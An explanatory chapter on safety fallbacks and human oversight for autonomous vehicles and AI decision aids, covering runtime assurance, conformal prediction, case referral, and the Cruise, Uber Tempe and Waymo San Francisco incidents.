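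## Choosing what the system does when it cannot continue safely

An alarm prevents harm only if the system then does something safer than continuing. Designers have to choose this fallback in advance, because the system may have less than a second to carry it out. They have five main options, and each one relies on something that could be missing when the alarm sounds.

| Fallback | When it suits | What it relies on |
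|---|---|---|
| Abstain: give no answer | Programs that give advice, on cases that can wait | Somebody else dealing with the case in time |
| Hand over to a person | Problems that develop slowly enough for the person to understand them | An alert, trained person with working controls |
| Degrade: carry on within tighter limits | Partial faults, such as a dirty camera on a shuttle that can slow down | Knowing what the fault affects |
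| Switch to a simpler controller | Machines that must keep moving, at least for a while | A backup that can recover from the current position and speed |
| Stop | Machines that are safe at rest | A safe place to stop and a safe way to get there |

Many systems arrange several fallbacks in order. An engineering analysis in a filing by Cruise (2024), a driverless taxi company that has since closed, describes five "degraded states" ranked by the severity of the fault. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finished its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returned to base. With a worse fault, it pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, a secondary system slowed it gradually and steered it away from places such as junctions. If it lost the main system completely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

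The scheme chooses a response based on how well the car can still drive, which makes sense when a part has broken. But a car whose parts all work can still misinterpret its surroundings, and the scheme then has no fault to rank.

### Systems that are safe at rest and systems that are not

A vehicle's fallback usually aims for a mitigated risk condition, a stable state with less risk, such as being parked off the road. The industry's older name for this is "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that the older term means only a "stable stopped" condition, which is not guaranteed to have the lowest risk available.

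An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a fixed-wing aircraft can instead circle in clear airspace and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Circling uses fuel, so it can only be temporary. The aircraft's designers also need a fallback that ends in a landing and works with whatever fuel remains.

Whether stopping is safe depends on the situation as well as the machine. A shuttle can stop safely in a car park but not on a level crossing. An X-ray program can stop at any moment, but stopping is unsafe for a patient with a collapsed lung who cannot wait until morning. Designers should therefore ask who would be harmed if the system stopped in a given situation, and how soon.

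### Runtime assurance

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues use this rescue to introduce *runtime assurance*, in which a simple, verified system overrides a controller that nobody can fully verify. That controller can be a person, as it was in the F-16, or a neural network. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s. It repeats the same steps many times a second:

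1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state the system would reach by following that command for one time step.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If it could, a switch passes the command on. If not, the switch uses the backup's command instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula. In slightly simpler notation,

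*u* = *u*_main if *x*′ ∈ *S*, and *u* = *u*_backup otherwise

where *x*′ is the predicted next state and *S* is the set of safe states.

*S* is defined so that the backup has time to recover. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule from states that are safe. A car driving at 100 mph toward a wall two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A state belongs in *S* only if the backup can keep the system within the rules from then on.

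The invented hospital shuttle's backup brakes hard, so a state is safe if the stopping distance is no greater than the distance to the nearest obstacle. At 60 km/h on a wet road, the earlier formula gives a stopping distance of 43.7 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the shuttle travels 1.7 metres between checks. If a stationary lorry is 45 metres ahead, continuing at the same speed until the next check would leave 43.3 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the backup has to brake now. If the monitor waited until the lorry was 20 metres away, the shuttle would hit it at about 49 km/h.

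Engineers can calculate *S* in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre at each step and check that it ends in a safe state. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), published by the standards body ASTM in 2021, turns this design into requirements, mainly for drones. Designers set bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them. Crossing the threshold activates the backup, and crossing the bounds means the whole arrangement has failed. The gap between the two has to allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. A wider gap is safer but causes more false activations. Designers should also prevent rapid switching back and forth, for example by keeping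 the backup in control until the aircraft is well clear of the threshold.

The method protects the aircraft only in states that a monitor can recognise as dangerous and from which a backup can recover. If *M*ᵢ is the set of states that monitor *i* covers and *R*ⱼ the set that backup *j* covers, ASTM defines the coverage of the whole system as

(*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …)

A state can satisfy this formula even if the monitor would select the wrong backup there. ASTM requires a priority scheme for selecting the backup, and designers have to test it separately.

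### What engineers still have to verify

Runtime assurance appeals mainly because it lets engineers leave the main controller unverified and update it without repeating the safety proof. They still have to verify the monitor, the switch, the backup and the software that checks incoming data. ASTM also warns against using the method to make up for a badly designed main controller, since the backup isn't designed to take over every few minutes.

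Verifying the backup can be difficult too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. The system accepts a series of commands from the backup only if a check shows that the series leads to safety. Otherwise it follows the last series that passed. This method provably prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

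Such proofs concern a mathematical model of the machine, and the real machine can differ. If unexpected ice cuts the shuttle's grip from 0.4 to 0.1, it needs about 150 metres to stop instead of 44. The monitor, still assuming the higher grip, would approve commands that end in a crash. Engineers can plan for the worst grip they consider possible, but the shuttle would then have to drive very slowly even on dry days.

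The problem is harder when the monitor relies on learned perception. The shuttle's monitor needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the camera network supplies it, the proof rests on the component that nobody could verify. ASTM allows the backup to use only data that have passed through a verified input manager, which checks that each reading is valid and consistent with physics and other measurements. These checks would catch a frozen sensor, or a lorry that seems to jump 30 metres in a tenth of a second. But if the network never detects a pedestrian, it reports a clear road, which the checks would accept as valid.

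The F-16's system largely avoids this problem because it can compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, which does not move. Road vehicles have no equivalent map for pedestrians. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex architecture for learned systems, partly because realistic ones cannot yet be completely verified, but the Simplex monitor still needs trustworthy inputs. Feeding the monitor from an independent sensor, such as the shuttle's laser scanner, partly solves this, although the vehicle will then brake for some harmless objects such as plastic bags.

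Most monitors of this kind also look only a short way ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing methods mainly check collisions and local manoeuvres, not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey. A shuttle could avoid every obstacle and still run out of battery in a tunnel.

### Abstaining and referring cases to people

A program that gives advice can decline to answer and refer the case to a person. Suppose a program reads 10,000 X-rays a week and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The clinic refers the 1,000 images with the lowest confidence scores to radiologists. If those contain 300 of the errors, 200 remain among the other 9,000, and the error rate on automatic reports falls to 2.2%. Referring 1,000 images at random would leave it at about 5%.

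The clinic's overall error rate also depends on the radiologists. If they misread 10% of these difficult images, they add 100 errors, and the overall rate is 3%. If they do no better than the program, the overall rate is still 5%, even though the clinic has paid for 1,000 extra readings.

Now suppose each referred image takes six minutes. The weekly load is 100 hours, which three radiologists can handle in 35 hours each. Then the clinic replaces its scanner, and 4,000 images a week fall below the same confidence threshold. They need 400 hours, or more than 11 radiologists. The clinic has several bad options:

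- If the three keep to six minutes an image, they read 1,050 a week, and the queue grows by 2,950 every week.
- If they read all 4,000, they have about 95 seconds for each, and rushed people make more mistakes.
- If the clinic refers only the least certain 1,000, the workload stays the same, but the program must report on 3,000 images it would otherwise have referred.

The last option keeps the queue short, but it can leave more errors in the automatic reports. Suppose the new scanner raises the program's errors to 1,500, with 1,200 of them among the 4,000 images below the threshold, including 400 among the 1,000 least certain. Referring all 4,000 leaves 300 errors in 6,000 automatic reports, or 5%. Referring only the 1,000 least certain leaves 1,100 errors in 9,000, or 12.2%.

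If a change such as a new scanner makes the program less confident and less accurate, a fixed confidence threshold sends more cases to staff, while referring a fixed share of cases lets more errors through. Clinics usually need a threshold, a limit on the queue and a plan for when the queue reaches that limit, such as sending patients to another hospital or going back to the old scanner. Referral based on confidence also misses wrong answers that the program gives with high confidence, as classifiers often do on unfamiliar inputs.

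### Conformal prediction

Confidence scores come with no promise about how often the program is right. *Conformal prediction* adds one. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The most common version works as follows:

1. Set aside *n* labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. For each case, calculate how poorly the correct label fits, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
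3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take number ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold *q*.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score is no higher than *q*.

With 999 cases and a miss rate of 10%, *q* is the 900th score. If that score is 0.85, each set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An image that the model rates as 70% pneumonia, 20% fluid and 10% healthy gets the set {pneumonia, fluid}. The clinic might issue automatic reports only for images whose set contains exactly one label, and refer the rest.

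The guarantee is that

P(*y* ∈ *C*(*x*)) ≥ 1 − α

where *C*(*x*) is the set for the new case. It holds for any model, even a bad one, though a bad model produces large sets. It requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900 of 1,000.

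If a clinic acts automatically on single-label sets, this guarantee does not limit the error rate among them to 10%. Among 10,000 images, a 10% miss rate allows 1,000 sets without the right label. If 5,000 images get one label each and all the misses are among them, 20% of the automatic reports are wrong and the guarantee still holds. The clinic has to measure the error rate for single-label sets separately.

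The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. In an example in *CLEAR* (2025), intervals built to contain the right value 90% of the time contained it at most 70% of the time for extreme inputs. If the figure for extreme inputs were exactly 70%, and these inputs rose from 5% of cases to half, the intervals would contain the right value about 81% of the time overall.

This kind of shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds when a fallback matters most. Researchers have several ways to recover part of the guarantee.

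For covariate shift, engineers can weight the old scores in the same way as test results, but this again fails for inputs the old data never included. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled data from the new conditions to estimate and reduce the loss of coverage caused by the shift. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) has the model label the new data, with some randomness where it is uncertain. On standard image datasets this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger, which in the clinic would mean more referrals and a longer queue.

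Another method adjusts the miss rate after every case:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − *e*)

Here *e* is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. After a miss, the next sets become larger. In the long run the share of misses approaches α, even if the data keep changing. But the method needs the right answer soon after each prediction, so it suits forecasting electricity demand better than reading X-rays.

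### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Abstaining leaves the next action to someone else. A vehicle's fallback is usually a physical manoeuvre, and it can injure people.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at a San Francisco junction and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise taxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that this second collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman judges the car more harshly. Exponent itself calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but the car sent its first braking command half a second later.

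Exponent's timeline, with one entry on remote staff from Koopman, shows what the car did next.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software wrongly records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still pulling over |
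| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel readings put the car in a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop |

The software recorded a side impact because the laser scanners could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg just before the collision. The car was programmed to respond to a side impact by stopping in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but a mislabelled edge on its map kept the software from recognising this. One camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so this was the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers, one that arises without a malfunction.

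The car had a suitable fallback but selected the wrong one. Cruise's designers had the software treat any unidentified object as a pedestrian, but they had no equally cautious rule for the location of an impact. If the software cannot distinguish a frontal impact from a side impact, it should choose the response that does the least harm if its classification is wrong, which here was to stay still.

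Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, and that it wait briefly for remote staff. Five seconds would have been enough for them to connect, though not necessarily to understand what had happened.

Staying still also has risks. Cruise's cars had previously blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged the company to get stopped cars out of traffic. Designers can compare the risks of moving and staying still. Suppose, with invented figures, that after a collision with an unidentified object there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone is under the car, and that waiting 30 seconds on a slow street carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of another vehicle hitting it. Waiting is better unless the second crash would be more than 100 times as harmful as moving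 the car with someone under it. On a freeway at night, moving could be better.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 vehicles, estimated that the company's software could cause a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the fault beforehand. Cruise produced the estimate in about three weeks by searching past driving data and running simulations. It could have run such simulations before the crash if somebody had listed "person under the car" as a hazard of pulling over.

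Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car still in the 2 October event that prompted the update. NHTSA never had to judge the update in driverless service. It closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Cruise had left the dragging out of its first crash report to NHTSA. The company admitted filing a false record and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

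The makers of the hospital shuttle could test its pull-over manoeuvre on a closed track, starting it on purpose with:

- a dummy under the shuttle, beside it and just in front of it
- a cyclist passing on the kerb side
- a wrong lane edge on the map
- no link to the control room
- the sensors that a collision would probably damage switched off

Testers should repeat each case at several speeds and record the whole manoeuvre, not just whether the shuttle stopped. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineers' association on draft United Nations rules for driverless vehicles, points out that the draft required makers to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict on the way there.

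## Giving people control that works in practice

Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within five seconds of the collision, but they had no real control over it. The car stopped because of a mismatch in its own wheel readings. Human control means people's practical ability to understand, correct, override and stop a system in time. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make oversight effective, and weapons policies call for human judgement over the use of force, but rules cannot give operators more time to act.

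### Four ways to share control

| Arrangement | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | What the action will change, and what a correct one would look like | Refuse or edit it as easily as approve it | As long as the task can wait |
| Supervision with a power to intervene | What the system is doing now, and which situations it handles badly | Take over at once, with controls that work | From the first visible sign of trouble to the harm, often a few seconds |
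| Remote assistance on request | What surrounds the vehicle, and what its question means | Give an answer the vehicle can use, or send somebody to it | As long as the vehicle can safely wait, including its time in the queue |
| Stopping or withdrawing a fleet | What is happening across the fleet and the city around it | Order a stop that leaves every vehicle somewhere safe | Minutes or hours |

Remote assistance works only if the system detects that it needs help. A car that classifies a flood as a puddle won't request help. Under the other three arrangements, a person has to notice the problem, which is harder when the system nearly always works.

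Requiring a person's consent for every action gives little control if that person doesn't have time to check each one. An office worker who spends 20 minutes a day approving 400 actions by a software agent has three seconds for each. Anyone who relies on approvals should first calculate how much time the reviewer will have for each action.

A regulator can also have the power to withdraw a fleet. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026, about six weeks after the first of that autumn's closed-lane incidents. A regulator can overrule a company that is reluctant to stop, but it usually learns of the problem later than the company does.

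### How long a handover takes

Suppose a car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and its driver needs 10 seconds to put down a phone, look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. The car covers 300 metres in that time. Braking to a stop on a dry road takes about 66 metres more, so the car has to alert the driver about 366 metres before the hazard.

Few sensors can give 10 seconds' warning of an object in the road. The test cars that Uber ran in 2018 had a laser scanner with a range of just over 100 metres and radar that reached 180 metres, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 180 metres in six seconds. A 10-second handover can work before the end of a mapped road or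 ahead of forecast snow, but not for an unexpected object such as a mattress in the lane.

Many drivers are faster than this. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, or 81 metres at this speed. Many of those experiments staged an emergency, which makes people hurry. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took back control at their own pace. The quickest took about 2 seconds and the slowest almost 26, in which time a car at this speed would travel 780 metres.

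If a designer allows only the time an average driver needs to take control, many drivers will have too little. These studies also measure when a driver takes control, but a driver can have both hands on the wheel before understanding what is wrong.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the automated system. The NTSB reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

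The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had not planned for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second at that point, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the operator to respond if the hazard was real. But the system did not alert her when that second began. The first warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which is far less than any of the takeover times above. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

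The operator had been streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance down lasted about five seconds and ended one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named her distraction as the probable cause.

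The board also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras pointing at operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving because the Uber and Volvo radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

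When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and kept Volvo's braking system on. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also gradually removed the one-second delay. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the cameras had begun to fix the oversight problem.

### Why people miss errors

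The Tempe operator broke a clear rule, but the NTSB also treated her distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the decline in attention that comes from watching a system that rarely fails. She had completed that route 73 times in automated mode. As a system becomes more reliable, its supervisor gets less practice at catching failures and sees less reason to look for them.

The board cites an experiment that isolates this effect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers two flight tasks to do by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system missed some faults, and the volunteers had to catch them. They caught 33% when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it kept changing. They did well when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

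Automation bias, the over-trust that Article 14 warns about, affects even people who are paying attention. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced and very experienced readers both graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the inexperienced readers graded about 20% correctly and the very experienced ones 46%. Clinics that refer difficult X-rays to a radiologist could avoid some of this bias by hiding the AI's suggestion until the radiologist has written down an answer.

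People who supervise software agents show a similar pattern. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Human review therefore helped least with the defects that automatic checks had missed, which is where a company would most want it to help.

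*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that reviewing finished work is not enough and that people must judge an agent's actions while it runs. But that turns the reviewer into a supervisor, who faces the same long, uneventful stretches of watching as the Tempe operator. The size of these effects in ordinary work is also uncertain. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success.

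### Ben Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. It also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person may also take the blame. In the Tempe case, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

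Under Green's alternative, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case.

People who defend oversight reply that it often fails because of poor design, and that better interfaces, training and workloads can fix this. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual warning alone. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made people think about a question before relying on the AI's advice, for example by deciding for themselves first. This reduced their reliance on wrong advice, but they disliked the designs that worked best, so a company may be tempted to remove them.

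Training has a weaker record. Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster if they have already been through one takeover. But the Tempe operator had completed a three-week course, and long experience only partly protected the radiologists.

The case for reducing workload is based on the gauge experiment, in which people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. Uber increased the workload when it removed the second operator, leaving one person to both watch the road and record events on a tablet.

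The evidence is also mixed on whether adding a person improves results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people steering a software agent did better than the agent alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. General review by a person may therefore add less as systems improve. People can still supply information the system lacks, such as what a client meant or which street the police have just closed.

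None of these replies defeats Green's main demand. If oversight works only with the right interface, training and workload, the organisation that relies on it should have to show that these are in place.

### Staffing a remote control room

Remote assistance spares staff long hours of watching, because they respond only when a vehicle requests help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents do not monitor the cars continuously, and a car can reject their advice. One agent can serve this many cars only if the cars request help at different times.

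The average number of busy staff is

staff = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

In an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, each car makes 0.5 requests an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. That is enough work to keep about 4.2 people constantly busy, so four people could not quite keep up. If requests arrive at random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 22 seconds with five staff and less than a second with eight.

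Now the city's traffic lights fail, and each car makes 10 requests an hour, for a total of 10,000. Answering them all would take about 83 people. The 20 people on duty in the control room can answer 2,400 an hour, so the backlog grows by 7,600 an hour.

The queue soon stops growing, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. It settles when only 240 cars are driving, since they produce the 2,400 requests an hour that the staff can answer. The other 760 cars are standing still, each waiting about 19 minutes for an answer.

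At that rate of requests, 20 people can support 240 moving cars, however the company manages the queue. The other 760 must wait in depots or at junctions, and the company can keep them out of junctions only by withdrawing them before the queue forms. Reducing requests to one per car per hour would help more, because the whole fleet would then need only about eight staff.

### The San Francisco power cut

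Waymo's cars faced these conditions on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, a car can send remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting in already congested streets.

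Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals had failed by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests surged at about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo noted that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but appears to have counted stops as cars.

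The city's records show what some of those stops did to other people. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before, and considers this an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency. Three affected the fire department:

- At about 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. This was during the hours in which Waymo reported no notable trouble.
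- A stalled car blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's emergency hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire reported at 5:32 p.m., although the city had sent Waymo and other operators two messages to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called about the car was still on hold at 5:53.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Passengers had the same problem. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a rider who tried customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked home. One event had filled the queues for cars, emergency services and passengers at once. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an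 emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

### Criticism and remedies

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Suspending earlier would have made it harder for people to get home, since some trains had also stopped. But the timing of reports to the city supports Koopman's view, because the largest number arrived between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Cars without passengers still take up the road until someone parks them, so a company has to start withdrawing them well before the streets are full.

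In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith adds that a company can make a staff shortage worse by assigning requests badly. Some of the stalled cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so the order in which staff released them mattered. Smith also writes that a car arguably should not count as fully able to drive itself if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. By that standard, waiting for an answer is a fallback only if the car has somewhere safe to wait.

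Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests for remote assistance. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and an alert warns managers when requests about dark traffic signals surge. Cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The staffing arithmetic suggests that this is more effective than hiring more staff, but it removes a human check that Waymo once considered prudent. It also works only if someone has anticipated the cause and the cars can receive the message.

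An earthquake could block streets and cut mobile networks at the same time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants rules requiring backup remote operations. Both favor requiring extra permits for fleets above a certain size. Proposed United Nations rules on driverless vehicles also cover situations where remote support is unavailable.

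City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and described a new system for ranking urgent problems and more training for hotline staff. According to the SFCTA, it would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it had for the cars in operation, or when it would increase its capacity. The traffic jams continued, and *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes cars that stalled, ran out of charge and needed towing, most notoriously on 4 July. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that the mayor afterwards asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. A congressman also proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

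Outsiders still cannot do the staffing calculation for any real fleet. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says the office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and all seven refused to say. The report also criticises communication delays, which at Waymo are typically 150 milliseconds one way from US centres and 250 from those abroad. Such delays could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but they were trivial in San Francisco, where cars waited minutes for an answer.

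Remote staff can answer promptly and still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children, then asked remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The car followed the agent's wrong answer, although all seven companies later assured the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A safer design would require stronger evidence for an answer that lets the car proceed than for one that keeps it stopped.

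### Testing human control

A test of human control should use the people who will be on duty, including the night shift, and the equipment they will have. The makers of the hypothetical hospital shuttle, who now run 60 vehicles from one control room, could test human control of the vehicles in four ways.

The control room can test its staff with surprise drills, much as airports regularly mix fake images of weapons in with real luggage to test security staff. The drills can use recorded scenes for which the testers know the right answer, such as a school bus with its stop arms out, as long as no real shuttle acts on the reply. Staff should know that drills happen but not when. The drills should include scenes in which the software gives a wrong suggestion with high confidence, and testers should count wrong answers as well as missed ones.

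**Measured response times.** Testers should time responses from when the problem first becomes visible until the vehicle is safe. Timing only from the alarm to the click leaves out how long people take to notice the problem, and noticing was what failed in Tempe. Testers should record separately how long people take to notice, understand and act, because each delay needs a different remedy. They should also report the slowest responses, because an average can hide them. If nine requests take 10 seconds and one takes five minutes, the average is only 39 seconds.

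**Stop-function tests.** Testers should use the stop control on a moving shuttle, one that is turning, one in a tunnel without a signal and one with a nearly empty battery, and check where each one stops. They should then order the whole fleet off the road and time how long the last vehicle takes to park. They should repeat this test with the authorised manager unreachable, to find out whether anyone else on duty has the power to give the order. A stopped shuttle should stay stopped until someone deliberately releases it.

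One power cut can disable traffic lights, mobile masts, the control room and the depot's chargers at the same time. Waymo's facilities lost power on 20 December, so it began calling cars back at about 3 p.m. Testers can simulate such a failure with 10 requests an hour from every shuttle, half the staff absent and dispatchers calling the hotline. If each request takes 30 seconds, 60 shuttles would need five people, and a control room with two on duty would fall behind at once.

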